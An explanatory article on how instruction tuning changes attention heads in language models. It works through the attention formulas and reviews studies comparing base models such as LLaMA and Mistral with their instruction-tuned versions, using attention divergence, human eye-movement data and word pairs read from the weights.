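# How instruction tuning changes what a language model attends to

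## What is an attention head, and what does instruction tuning do to a model?

Instruction tuning is further training for a large language model. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues, and train it on prompts paired with the responses they want. The resulting tuned model does what a prompt asks. An attention head is a unit inside the model that determines, for each piece of text, which earlier pieces the model takes information from. Researchers compare the heads of a base model with those of its tuned version to try to find out what the training changes. For example, they test whether the heads give more weight to a word such as "summarize" after tuning, and whether that explains why the tuned model writes a summary.

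The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter uses one question to show how instruction tuning changes a model's behavior. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. A tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. Both models have the same architecture and differ only in their weights.

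### How a head works

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. In the original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced, each vector has 512 numbers; current models use thousands. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that run in parallel and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through the attention heads.

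Each layer of a transformer reads a token's vector and adds its own result to it, rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running representation the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Heads in the same layer add their results independently, so a researcher can isolate one head and study its contribution. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, but large transformers add up their results in the same way. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

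Each head has four learned matrices: query, key, value and output weights. Stack the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt as the rows of a matrix X. Multiplying X by the query weights gives a matrix of queries, Q, and multiplying it by the key weights gives a matrix of keys, K. The attention pattern is then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each by the row's total, so every row of A sums to one. Before that step the model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, and a token can therefore draw only on itself and on what precedes it. The division by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, Vaswani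 and colleagues note, their dot product has variance d, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely moves the weights.

As an example, we treat the prompt "Summarize this email" as three tokens and set d to 4, so √d is 2. If we use (2, 0, 1, 1) as the query at "email" and invent the keys, the last row of the attention pattern is as follows.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
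|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| this | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| email | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

So at "email", this head takes two thirds of its information from "Summarize". The row for "Summarize" would be 1, 0, 0, since nothing comes before it.

Queries and keys determine only where a head gets information, while the information it moves depends on the value and output weights. Suppose the value weights produce the vectors (3, 0) for "Summarize", (0, 1) for "this" and (1, 1) for "email". The head averages them using the weights in the table and gets (2.24, 0.33). The output weights turn this short vector into a full-length one, which the head adds to the running representation at "email". Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to get information and choosing what to move are completely separable operations.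 Doubling the value vector for "Summarize" changes the average from (2.24, 0.33) to (4.24, 0.33) without changing the attention pattern. A study that compares only attention patterns will miss any such change.

A word can also lose attention because of a change elsewhere in the prompt, since the weights in a row must sum to one. Suppose training raises the score for "Summarize" from 4 to 6 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The weights become 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. "Email" has lost more than half of its weight, although neither its key nor its score has changed.

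Mistral 7B (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*, 2023) uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. A change to one key matrix affects several heads at once, so those heads do not count as independent evidence. Mistral 7B also limits each layer's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens.

### What the training consists of

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the objective of instruction tuning in one line. Given k pairs of instructions and responses, training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

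(1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

A model assigns a probability to a response one token at a time, so each logarithm splits into a sum with one term per response token. Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as the original training, but on different text, and developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so tuning doesn't train the model to predict what users write. Tuning still changes how the model processes the prompt, because the response tokens attend to the prompt tokens and the error signal travels back through those connections to the query, key and value weights. Some developers do include the prompt's tokens in the sum. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, also trained on instruction tokens and found that this helped most when long instructions were paired with short outputs.

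The training examples also need to show where the request ends and the reply begins. A chat template does this with special tokens that mark which parts of a conversation belong to the user and which to the assistant. The role names in these tokens may matter little, since Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the names with arbitrary letters.

The change in behaviour can be large. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, generate about 52,000 instructions with example inputs and outputs, then tuned the same model on them. On tasks it had not trained on, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9.

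Instruction tuning may not teach the model much that is new. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted. An automatic judge preferred this model's answers to those of a normally tuned model 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's answers won 2.4% of the time. They also measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. The base model did so in 80.4% of cases and the tuned model in 77.4%. The base model seems to connect instructions with suitable answers already, and tuning seems mainly to make those answers probable enough to appear. If so, the attention heads should change only modestly, though tests of behaviour cannot confirm that. Base models' original training data may also have included instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues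 could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got almost the same win rate.

Most commercial models go through further training after instruction tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes instruction tuning from preference training and reinforcement learning. In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to a prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a score, based for example on whether a mathematical answer is correct, determines which become more probable. Instruction tuning corrects the model token by token against a given text, whereas both later methods rely on an assessment of the whole response.

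These stages change different proportions of a model's weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised tuning on given responses, which includes instruction tuning, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Preference training and reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged, and their changes were spread about evenly over the layers and the matrices within them. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the data, because text close to what the model would already write requires few corrections. Consistent with this, supervised tuning on a model's own selected outputs also changed few weights. Their count does not measure how far the weights moved.

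### Why base and tuned models can be compared head by head

The comparisons use pairs of public models. LLaMA is a family of base models from Meta, and Vicuna is a LLaMA model that academic researchers tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* announcement. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B was released with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developers tuned on public instruction datasets. Meta tuned the Instruct version of Llama 3.1, a later model, on public instruction datasets and more than 25 million synthetic examples, according to *MultiMed-ST* (2025). That model also went through preference training, so a difference between it and its base may come from either stage, which makes Vicuna a better model for studying instruction tuning alone.

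An instruction-tuned model can be compared with its base head by head because it starts as an exact copy and changes in small steps. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2's developers used a peak learning rate, which sets the size of each step, of 0.0003 in the original training and 0.00001 in instruction tuning. Head 3 of layer 10 in Vicuna descends from head 3 of layer 10 in LLaMA and uses the same coordinates, so subtracting one from the other makes sense, though only experiments can show whether the two still do the same job. The same comparison between two unrelated models would be meaningless. Heads in a layer add up their results, so their order is arbitrary. The directions of the running representation are arbitrary too. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two models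 trained from different random starting points will therefore settle into different arrangements.

Before-and-after comparisons of this kind are older than instruction tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and that users fine-tuned for one task at a time. They compared each of BERT's 144 heads before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks by measuring the similarity of its attention patterns, and found the largest changes in the last two layers on all but one task. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) and *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) both found changes at the special token whose vector BERT uses to summarise its input. The second paper also found that the average pattern elsewhere stayed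 roughly the same. *DeformAr* (2025) applied the same method to BERT models that pick out names in Arabic and English text.

### Instruction verbs

Much of the work on tuned models concerns instruction verbs, which name the requested task, such as "write", "create" or "classify". In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported that heads in tuned models relate more words to these verbs than heads in base models do. They based their list of 45 verbs on the Self-Instruct work and on OpenAI's paper about InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model.

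To see how varied their generated instructions were, Wang and colleagues ran each one through the Berkeley Neural Parser, which maps a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. They took the verb closest to the root and its first direct noun object, such as "write" and "essay" from "Write an essay about school safety". About half of the instructions (26,559 of 52,445) had this structure. The rest were mostly questions, such as "Which of these statements are true?", or contained more complex clauses, as in "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not." The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, made up just 14% of the set.

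A finding about instruction verbs therefore covers only some of the ways people ask for things. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is a request but has no instruction verb.

### Three meanings of "changed attention"

A claim that tuning changed a model's attention may mean that an attention head's weights changed, that its attention pattern on some text changed, or that the model's answer came to depend more on some word. These changes require different measurements, and one can occur without the others.

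Changes to a head's weights can be studied without running the model on a prompt. Wu and colleagues use a head's query and key weights to list pairs of words that the head tends to relate, then compare the lists from before and after tuning. A pair's presence on the list does not establish that the head relates those two words in any actual prompt.

To find changed patterns, researchers run the same text through both models and compare the tables of attention weights, as Kovaleva and colleagues did with BERT. The result depends on the text, the head and the layers below it. Those layers matter because they all contribute to the running representation from which the head computes its queries and keys. Tuning could leave the query and key weights of layer 20 untouched and still shift its attention patterns by altering layer 3.

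Dependence is how much a prompt word affects the model's output. Wu and colleagues define the importance of a prompt word for a response word as the drop in the response word's probability when the prompt word is removed. They estimate this drop from gradients to save computation. Such an estimate, called an attribution, covers the whole network, including value weights and feed-forward networks, and does not identify which component is responsible. In the worked example, tuning could double the value vector for "Summarize" and make the answer depend far more on that word while its attention weight stayed at 0.67.

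## How much does attention on the same text change after tuning?

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first study to compare attention patterns on the same text before and after instruction tuning. Its models date from early 2023, so the results may not hold for current systems.

Gao and colleagues compared LLaMA with Vicuna and with Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples that GPT-3 generated using the Self-Instruct method. They tested each model with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) and trained the 13B Alpaca themselves. The text came from the Reading Brain dataset, which contains five English articles on science and technology, each with about 30 sentences of about ten words. The models processed one sentence at a time.

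LLaMA splits some words into several tokens, so the researchers first merged each word's tokens into one row and one column of the attention pattern. They dropped the token that marks the start of the text, because the dataset's human readers never saw it, and rescaled each row to sum to one. To compare models, they also averaged the patterns of all the heads in a layer, which left one pattern per layer for each sentence.

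### Measuring the gap between two rows

Suppose that a word's row of attention weights is P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the base model and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the tuned one. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the rows are identical. Here KL(P‖Q) is 0.085. Swapping the rows gives a slightly different number, 0.092. The formula that Gao and colleagues print removes this asymmetry by averaging the two directions:

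D = ½ [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)] ≈ 0.089

They then add up D over the rows of a sentence and average over sentences.

The paper calls this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each row with the midpoint of the two rows, here (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), and averages the two results, which gives about 0.022.

The error probably doesn't affect the main conclusions. Gao and colleagues compared every difference with a reference value from the same formula, and for similar rows the printed measure is about four times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the order stays the same. The ratio grows when one model gives a word almost no attention. For the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.001, 0.999), the printed formula gives 1.72 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.21. The printed formula has no upper limit, while the Jensen-Shannon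 divergence can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), so a few extreme rows could change the outcome of a close comparison.

Dropping the start token has a larger effect on the numbers. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token whatever the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3. They made up 92.47% of heads in LLaMA2-7B, a successor to the model that Gao and colleagues used, and 92.88% in its chat version. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on the start token and 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 on three words. Rescaling the three word weights gives row P above. If the tuned version of the head puts 0.9 on the start token and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 on the words, rescaling gives Q. The divergence between the original rows is 0.009, and rescaling makes it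 ten times larger.

Removing the start token before comparing rows also hides any change in the sink. In three of the four pairs that Gu and colleagues compared, the share of heads with a sink differed by less than one percentage point between the base and chat models. In the fourth, Mistral-7B, it fell from 97.49% to 88.34%.

### Plain sentences: a small change

A divergence of 0.089 is hard to interpret on its own, so Gao and colleagues counted a divergence as large if it exceeded the one between two releases of Vicuna 13B, v0 and v1.1. These releases share their training data and differ only in the separators between turns and in a detail of how training computes the loss.

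On plain sentences, only Vicuna 13B's averaged attention differed from LLaMA's by more than the yardstick, which is how much a minor revision of the training recipe changed Vicuna's attention. Vicuna 7B and both Alpaca models stayed below it. Going from 7B to 13B changed attention by more than the yardstick in all three families. The contrast is less surprising given that Meta trained the two sizes of LLaMA separately, while a tuned model starts as a copy of its base.

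A yardstick based on one pair of models is weak evidence either way. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, with the same recipe, changing only the random seed between runs. They measured which of the model's internal features tend to be active together, rather than its attention. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. More than half of the apparent effect of tuning in a single comparison could therefore be variation between runs.

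Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on what a comparison with reruns can establish. If tuning changed a model no more than a rerun does, the base would look like one more run, and any of the k + 1 models could happen to be the odd one out. The base could therefore stand apart from all k reruns by chance with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1), which is one in five for four runs and one in three for two, however large the gap. Gao and colleagues had two runs, and neither was an exact rerun of the other. Their result for Vicuna 13B therefore shows a change larger than the small difference between one particular pair of models, and another pair might have given a different threshold. Their finding that most of the tuned models changed little is safer, since they chose the 13B pair partly because it gave a lower threshold than the 7B pair.

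### Sentences with a request in front

The effects of instruction tuning may not show up on plain sentences, which contain no instruction. Gao and colleagues also put a request before each sentence, either "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:", and compared each model's attention with and without the request.

Attention shifted by more than the yardstick in all the models, especially in the shallower layers. In the deeper layers, the shift faded in LLaMA, the base model, but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. So the base model's attention already depended on whether a request was present, and tuning extended that dependence to the deeper layers. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that base models already connect instructions with suitable responses. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change in the deeper layers may help the model respond suitably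 to the request, but they did not test this.

The control was a prefix of random words, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion." In most layers, it did not shift the tuned models' attention significantly more than LLaMA's, so the extra shift in the tuned models is not a reaction to just any added text. But unlike the random words, the requests are fluent English, end in a colon and refer to "this sentence", so the tuned models could be responding to any sensible introduction rather than to instructions. A prefix such as "Yesterday my teacher read this sentence aloud:" would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also used only two requests, both about rewriting a sentence.

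The "sensitivity to instructions" measurement is narrower than its name suggests, because the researchers removed the prefix and rescaled the weights within the original sentence before comparing the patterns. The results show how a request changes the attention among the sentence's words, but not how much attention those words give to a request word such as "translate". Suppose a row gives 0.6 to the request and 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04 to three words of the sentence. Rescaling returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the row on the plain sentence was also (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the measured shift is zero, even though the head gives most of its attention to the request. Whether tuned heads relate more words to instruction verbs is a separate question, which Wu and colleagues studied using word pairs read from the model's weights.

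Gao and colleagues also measured these patterns while the model was processing the prompt and predicting a single next token. They acknowledge that attention may differ once the model is writing its translation.

### Comparison with human eye movements

The Reading Brain dataset records the eye movements of 52 native English speakers and 56 non-native speakers as they read the same sentences. Gao and colleagues used these recordings to test whether tuning makes a model's attention more like a person's. For each reader and sentence, they made a table of how often the eyes jumped from one word to another. They kept only the jumps back to earlier words because these models can attend only backwards.

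They then fitted a linear regression that predicts a reader's jumps from the attention weights of all the heads in a layer, this time without averaging over heads. They used the best layer's score as the model's score. Because people differ from one another, they divided this score by the one they got when predicting individual readers from their group's average. A score of 100% would mean that the model predicts a reader as well as the group average does.

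| Model | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.04% | 62.44% |
| Alpaca 7B | 52.51% | 61.71% |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.90% | 61.19% |
| LLaMA 13B | 55.66% | 64.20% |
| Alpaca 13B | 55.05% | 63.46% |
| Vicuna 13B | 54.26% | 61.31% |

The tuned models score lower than their bases in every row, but the differences are very small. The average of the native readers explains only about 16% of the variation in one reader's jumps, so LLaMA 7B's score of 53.04% corresponds to about 8% of that variation, and its lead over Vicuna 7B to about 0.2%. One of the eight comparisons is also uncertain, because the paper prints Alpaca 13B's score for non-native readers as 63.46% in one table and 64.46% in another, and the second figure would put Alpaca above LLaMA.

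In layer-by-layer tests at 7B, Vicuna resembled native readers significantly more than LLaMA did in nine layers and significantly less in eight. The decline was more consistent at 13B, where resemblance rose in five layers and fell in 14 for Vicuna, and rose in four and fell in 16 for Alpaca. Comparisons with brain scans of the same readers showed no consistent decline at 7B, where Vicuna's resemblance was slightly higher than LLaMA's (11.35% against 11.02%).

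Gao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does "small but significant harm" to human resemblance and may damage a model's perception of language. The first claim fits their 13B results fairly well. The second relies on a correlation across nine models, where models with more human-like attention also predicted the next word better. Both properties improve with model size, so the correlation is weak evidence of how a one-point drop in resemblance affects a model of fixed size.

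Earlier work found no such drop. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared BERT's attention with how long 12 people looked at each word. Tuning BERT to classify sentiment or to identify relations in a sentence did not significantly change the correlation, which depended much more on how they summarised attention. Attention averaged over the last layer's heads correlated weakly or not at all with human gaze, whereas a method that traces attention through all the layers correlated about as well as an established model of human reading.

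A more human-like attention pattern is not necessarily more useful. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, base and tuned, on sequences such as AAABAAA, where the task is to supply the next symbol. In every model, the heads that attend to the symbol that appears only once correlated with where people looked, at 0.373 on average. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B only lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. The task is far from ordinary reading, but the result shows that a head can attend to what people look at and still contribute little to the answer.

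### Attention to the previous word and other trivial patterns

Some attention patterns depend only on position. Gao and colleagues chose three that they call trivial: attending to the first word of the sentence, to the previous word and to the word itself. They wrote each as a table of ones and zeros and measured how well the three tables together predict a layer's attention.

Alpaca and Vicuna relied on these trivial patterns more than LLaMA did in the deeper layers and slightly less in the second quarter of the network. Overall, tuning increased reliance on the patterns, but by less than scaling from 7B to 13B reduced it. Among the human readers, the patterns explained about 9% of the variation for non-native speakers and 5% for native speakers. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that the patterns are associated with weaker understanding.

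That is a doubtful inference for a language model. Elhage and colleagues showed that in small transformers, some heads attend to the previous token, and heads in a later layer use their output to continue a repeated sequence. A rise in previous-word attention could therefore be part of a useful mechanism, and the regression can't distinguish this from attention that does nothing.

### What an average over heads hides

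Suppose a layer has two heads. Before tuning, the first gives the verb in a request a weight of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. After tuning, the two weights are swapped. The average is 0.5 both times, so the divergence between the averages is zero even though both heads changed almost completely. Averaging also dilutes a change in a single head. In a layer of 32 heads, if one head raises its weight on a word from 0.1 to 0.9, the average rises by 0.025.

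For rows that sum to one, the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the head-by-head divergences, so averaging over heads can only understate the change. The small changes that Gao and colleagues found on plain sentences are therefore compatible with large changes in individual heads. However, averaging makes the arbitrary order of the heads irrelevant, which allows comparisons between models of different sizes.

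Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning suggest that opposite changes in attention within one model are common. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) maps every head of a model before and after the model was trained to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It reports that attention between the document and the query rose throughout layers 8 to 22, while attention between matching words mostly fell from layer 11 on. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later layers.

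In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, Mishra (2025) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to summarise news. The two heads that changed most had divergences of 0.85 and 0.78, while the highest figure for any whole layer was 0.024. The layer figures can't be simple means of the head figures, since GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer and a single head at 0.85 would bring its layer's mean to at least 0.07. They may come from averaged attention, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so these figures are at most an illustration.

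### Newer models

The nearest studies from 2025 and 2026 each differ from Gao and colleagues' comparison in an important way. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use the most similar method in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence for each head separately before averaging, so opposite changes can't cancel. However, their models learned a single task, such as sentiment classification or translation, rather than general instruction following.

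Li and colleagues found an average divergence of about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. A value of 7 is extreme. If a base head puts all its weight on one word, the divergence reaches 7 only when the tuned head gives that word less than a thousandth of its weight. They attribute the difference between models to size, arguing that a larger model already has more features it can reuse. They tested only four models from three families, so this explanation remains a guess. Their results do show that fine-tuning doesn't always leave attention nearly unchanged.

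*OI-Bench* (2026) adds an option, E, to multiple-choice questions to test whether it sways the model. It compares attention head by head between a base model and versions that had gone through later stages of training, either preference training or reinforcement learning. In those versions, attention to option E was lower or about the same across most heads in the deep layers. Attention to the other options shifted too.

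The best evidence on newer pairs of base and instruction-following models comes from *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026). They tested 15 models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 families, all but one of them in matched pairs. They gave each model the same word several times, with other words in between, and measured how much attention went back to the earlier occurrences, relative to an even spread over the text. The base models consistently gave those occurrences more than an even share, while the tuned models varied. In the tuned Qwen 2.5 models, the share fell steadily from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and was below even in the largest.

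This looks like a larger change than Gao and colleagues found, and it affects a specific kind of attention that a measure of overall divergence could easily miss. It also complicates the idea that tuning makes models less human. In Ren and Wang's experiments, repeating a word helped people less as the gap between occurrences grew. Most of the tuned models showed the same pattern, while the base models benefited equally at every gap. But repetition hurt the performance of some tuned models, which it never did for people.

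The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about instruction tuning. Some of the tuned models had also gone through preference training. Only the tuned models received the prompts inside a chat template, and its extra tokens could have taken some of the attention that the base models gave to the repeated words.

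## How can a head's word pairs be read from its weights?

Wu and colleagues read a head's word pairs from its weights so that the result would not depend on which example texts they chose. They did this for LLaMA and Mistral 7B and their tuned versions, Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### Scoring every pair of words

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, had already read weights as relations between words. They took an idea that Elhage and colleagues had used on toy transformers and applied it to full models, mainly GPT-2. If a head received plain embeddings, e_a for word a and e_b for word b, its score for the two words would be

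s(a, b) = (e_a W_Q) · (e_b W_K)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. No prompt appears in this formula, so Dar and colleagues could score every pair of vocabulary items and list the highest. GPT-2 has 50,257 items in its vocabulary, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs per head.

An exact translation from the model's vectors to the vocabulary would use a pseudo-inverse of the embedding table instead of the embeddings. Dar and colleagues preferred the embeddings because people can read only the top of a list. They tested how well each option preserves dot products when only the 1,000 largest entries are kept. The embeddings scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10, where 1 is perfect.

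Their best evidence that such readings can detect the effects of training comes from a small GPT-2 model. They tuned its top three layers to classify film reviews, subtracted the old weights from the new, and looked for the words that best matched the differences. These were often words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", including for the query and key weights. However, film reviews have a distinctive vocabulary, whereas instruction tuning covers almost every subject.

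Wu and colleagues found the lists of top pairs too redundant to describe a head, and the lists that Dar and colleagues printed support this. For one head in the large version of GPT-2, at least ten pairs contain "Copyright", matched with words such as "Contents", "Methods", "Abstract" and "Wisconsin", and "tonight" appears with five days of the week. A word with a large query scores highly with every word that has a large key, so a few words can fill the list. Ten query words and ten key words make 100 pairs, and any other relation then falls below the cut-off.

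### Splitting the score into dimensions

A dot product is a sum with one term for each dimension of the query and key:

s(a, b) = Σ_d (e_a · q_d)(e_b · k_d)

Here q_d and k_d are the columns of W_Q and W_K for dimension d. A head in LLaMA 7B has 128 dimensions. Dar and colleagues had also split heads in this way, and found that the top words of a query column overlap with those of its matching key column more than chance would predict. Wu and colleagues turned the split into a procedure for listing pairs:

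1. For each dimension, take the 100 words with the largest e · q_d and the 100 words with the largest e · k_d.
2. Combine each of the 100 query words with each of the 100 key words, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Keep a pair only if its two words are similar enough according to GloVe, a public set of word vectors that other researchers derived from how often words occur near each other.
4. Count how many dimensions each remaining pair appears in. The most frequent pairs describe the head.

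The threshold in step 3 differs from word to word. Wu and colleagues measured each word's cosine similarity to 1,000 frequent words and set its threshold at the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations. A pair's similarity has to exceed the higher of the two words' thresholds, so a word that resembles many others is paired only with words that are especially similar to it.

They added the filter because a single dimension often responds to several unrelated kinds of words, so most of the 10,000 pairs are accidental. They reasoned that heads relate words within the same text, so a meaningful pair should consist of words that tend to occur together.

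### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have three entries and a head has two dimensions. The head's query columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its key columns are (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). Six words then have the following queries and keys.

| Word | Embedding | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4) | (−4, −4) |
| add | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| river | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
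| essay | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| sum | (1, −1, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| poem | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |

With the query word first in each pair, the full scores are 32 for write–essay, 16 for write–sum, 12 for add–essay and 9 for add–sum. The top three pairs all contain "write" or "essay", and a list of only three would miss the sensible pair add–sum.

The procedure of Wu and colleagues, with the top two words in place of the top 100, gives these candidates:

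- In dimension 1, the query words are "write" and "add" and the key words are "essay" and "sum". The pairs are write–essay, write–sum, add–essay and add–sum.
- In dimension 2, the query words are "write" and "river" and the key words are "essay" and "poem". The pairs are write–essay, write–poem, river–essay and river–poem.

For the filter, suppose the similarities of "write" to the 1,000 frequent words have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The threshold for "write" is then 0.10 + 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.39. If the threshold for "essay" is 0.35 and the two words have a similarity of 0.60, the pair passes. Suppose write–poem and add–sum also pass and the other four pairs fail. The final list is write–essay, which appears in two dimensions, then write–poem and add–sum, which appear in one each.

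### Measuring how much a list has changed

To compare a head before and after tuning, Wu and colleagues took the top 100 pairs from each model and divided the number of pairs on both lists by the number of distinct pairs on either:

M = |base ∩ tuned| / |base ∪ tuned|

The change between two lists of word pairs is 1 − M, where M is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both lists. If two lists of 100 pairs share 80, each also has 20 pairs of its own, so there are 120 distinct pairs. M is then 80/120, or 67%, and the change is 33%.

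This measure, the Jaccard index, makes changes look larger than a count of replaced pairs would. If 90 of a head's 100 pairs are shared, the change is 18%, and if 50 are shared, it is 67%. Wu and colleagues plot changes of roughly 20% to 35%, which means that tuning replaced about 11 to 21 of a head's 100 pairs.

Some of that turnover may be noise. Pairs are ranked by how many of 128 dimensions contain them, so many pairs near the cut-off are probably tied, and a tiny change in the weights could swap them. The comparison also includes only one tuned version of each base model, so differences between tuning runs, like those Chen and colleagues measured, could account for part of the change.

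An appendix also reports that each head in the last layer of LLaMA kept between 60.46% and 74% of its pairs. The lowest figure can't be the overlap of two lists of exactly 100 pairs, because 75 shared pairs give 60% and 76 give 61.3%. The figure may come from longer lists or from an average over dimensions.

### The dimensions are partly arbitrary

Splitting a head into dimensions assumes that each dimension means something on its own. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is doubtful. In a transformer without rotary position encoding, multiplying a head's query weights by an invertible matrix and applying the matching inverse to its key weights leaves every attention score unchanged.

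Rotating the axes of the head in the worked example by 45 degrees changes each query (q₁, q₂) to ((q₁ + q₂)/√2, (q₂ − q₁)/√2), and changes each key in the same way. The query of "write" and the key of "essay" both become (5.66, 0), and their score is still 32. All the other scores also stay the same, so the head behaves exactly as before.

The top words change. In the new dimension 1, the top query words are "write" and "add" and the top key words are "essay" and "sum". In the new dimension 2, "river" and "poem" are the top query words and also the top key words. A word paired with itself always passes the filter, as with javascript–javascript in the published lists. The final list is therefore write–essay, add–sum, river–river and poem–poem. This list and the original contain five distinct pairs between them and share two, so the overlap measure gives a change of 60% even though the head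 has not changed. The list includes river–river, whose full score is zero, because the procedure never checks the full score.

Wu and colleagues' lists are more varied than Dar and colleagues', but they depend on the choice of axes. Dar and colleagues' lists do not have this problem, because changing the axes does not change the full score.

LLaMA and Mistral 7B use rotary position encoding, which removes most of this freedom. It groups a head's dimensions into pairs, or planes, and rotates queries and keys within each plane by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each plane. A transformation that mixes planes therefore no longer cancels out. Tran and colleagues prove that only rotation and scaling within each plane remain. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the free parameters from 16,384 to 128. *GaugeQuant* (2026) derives the same restriction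 for rotations, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor still has no effect.

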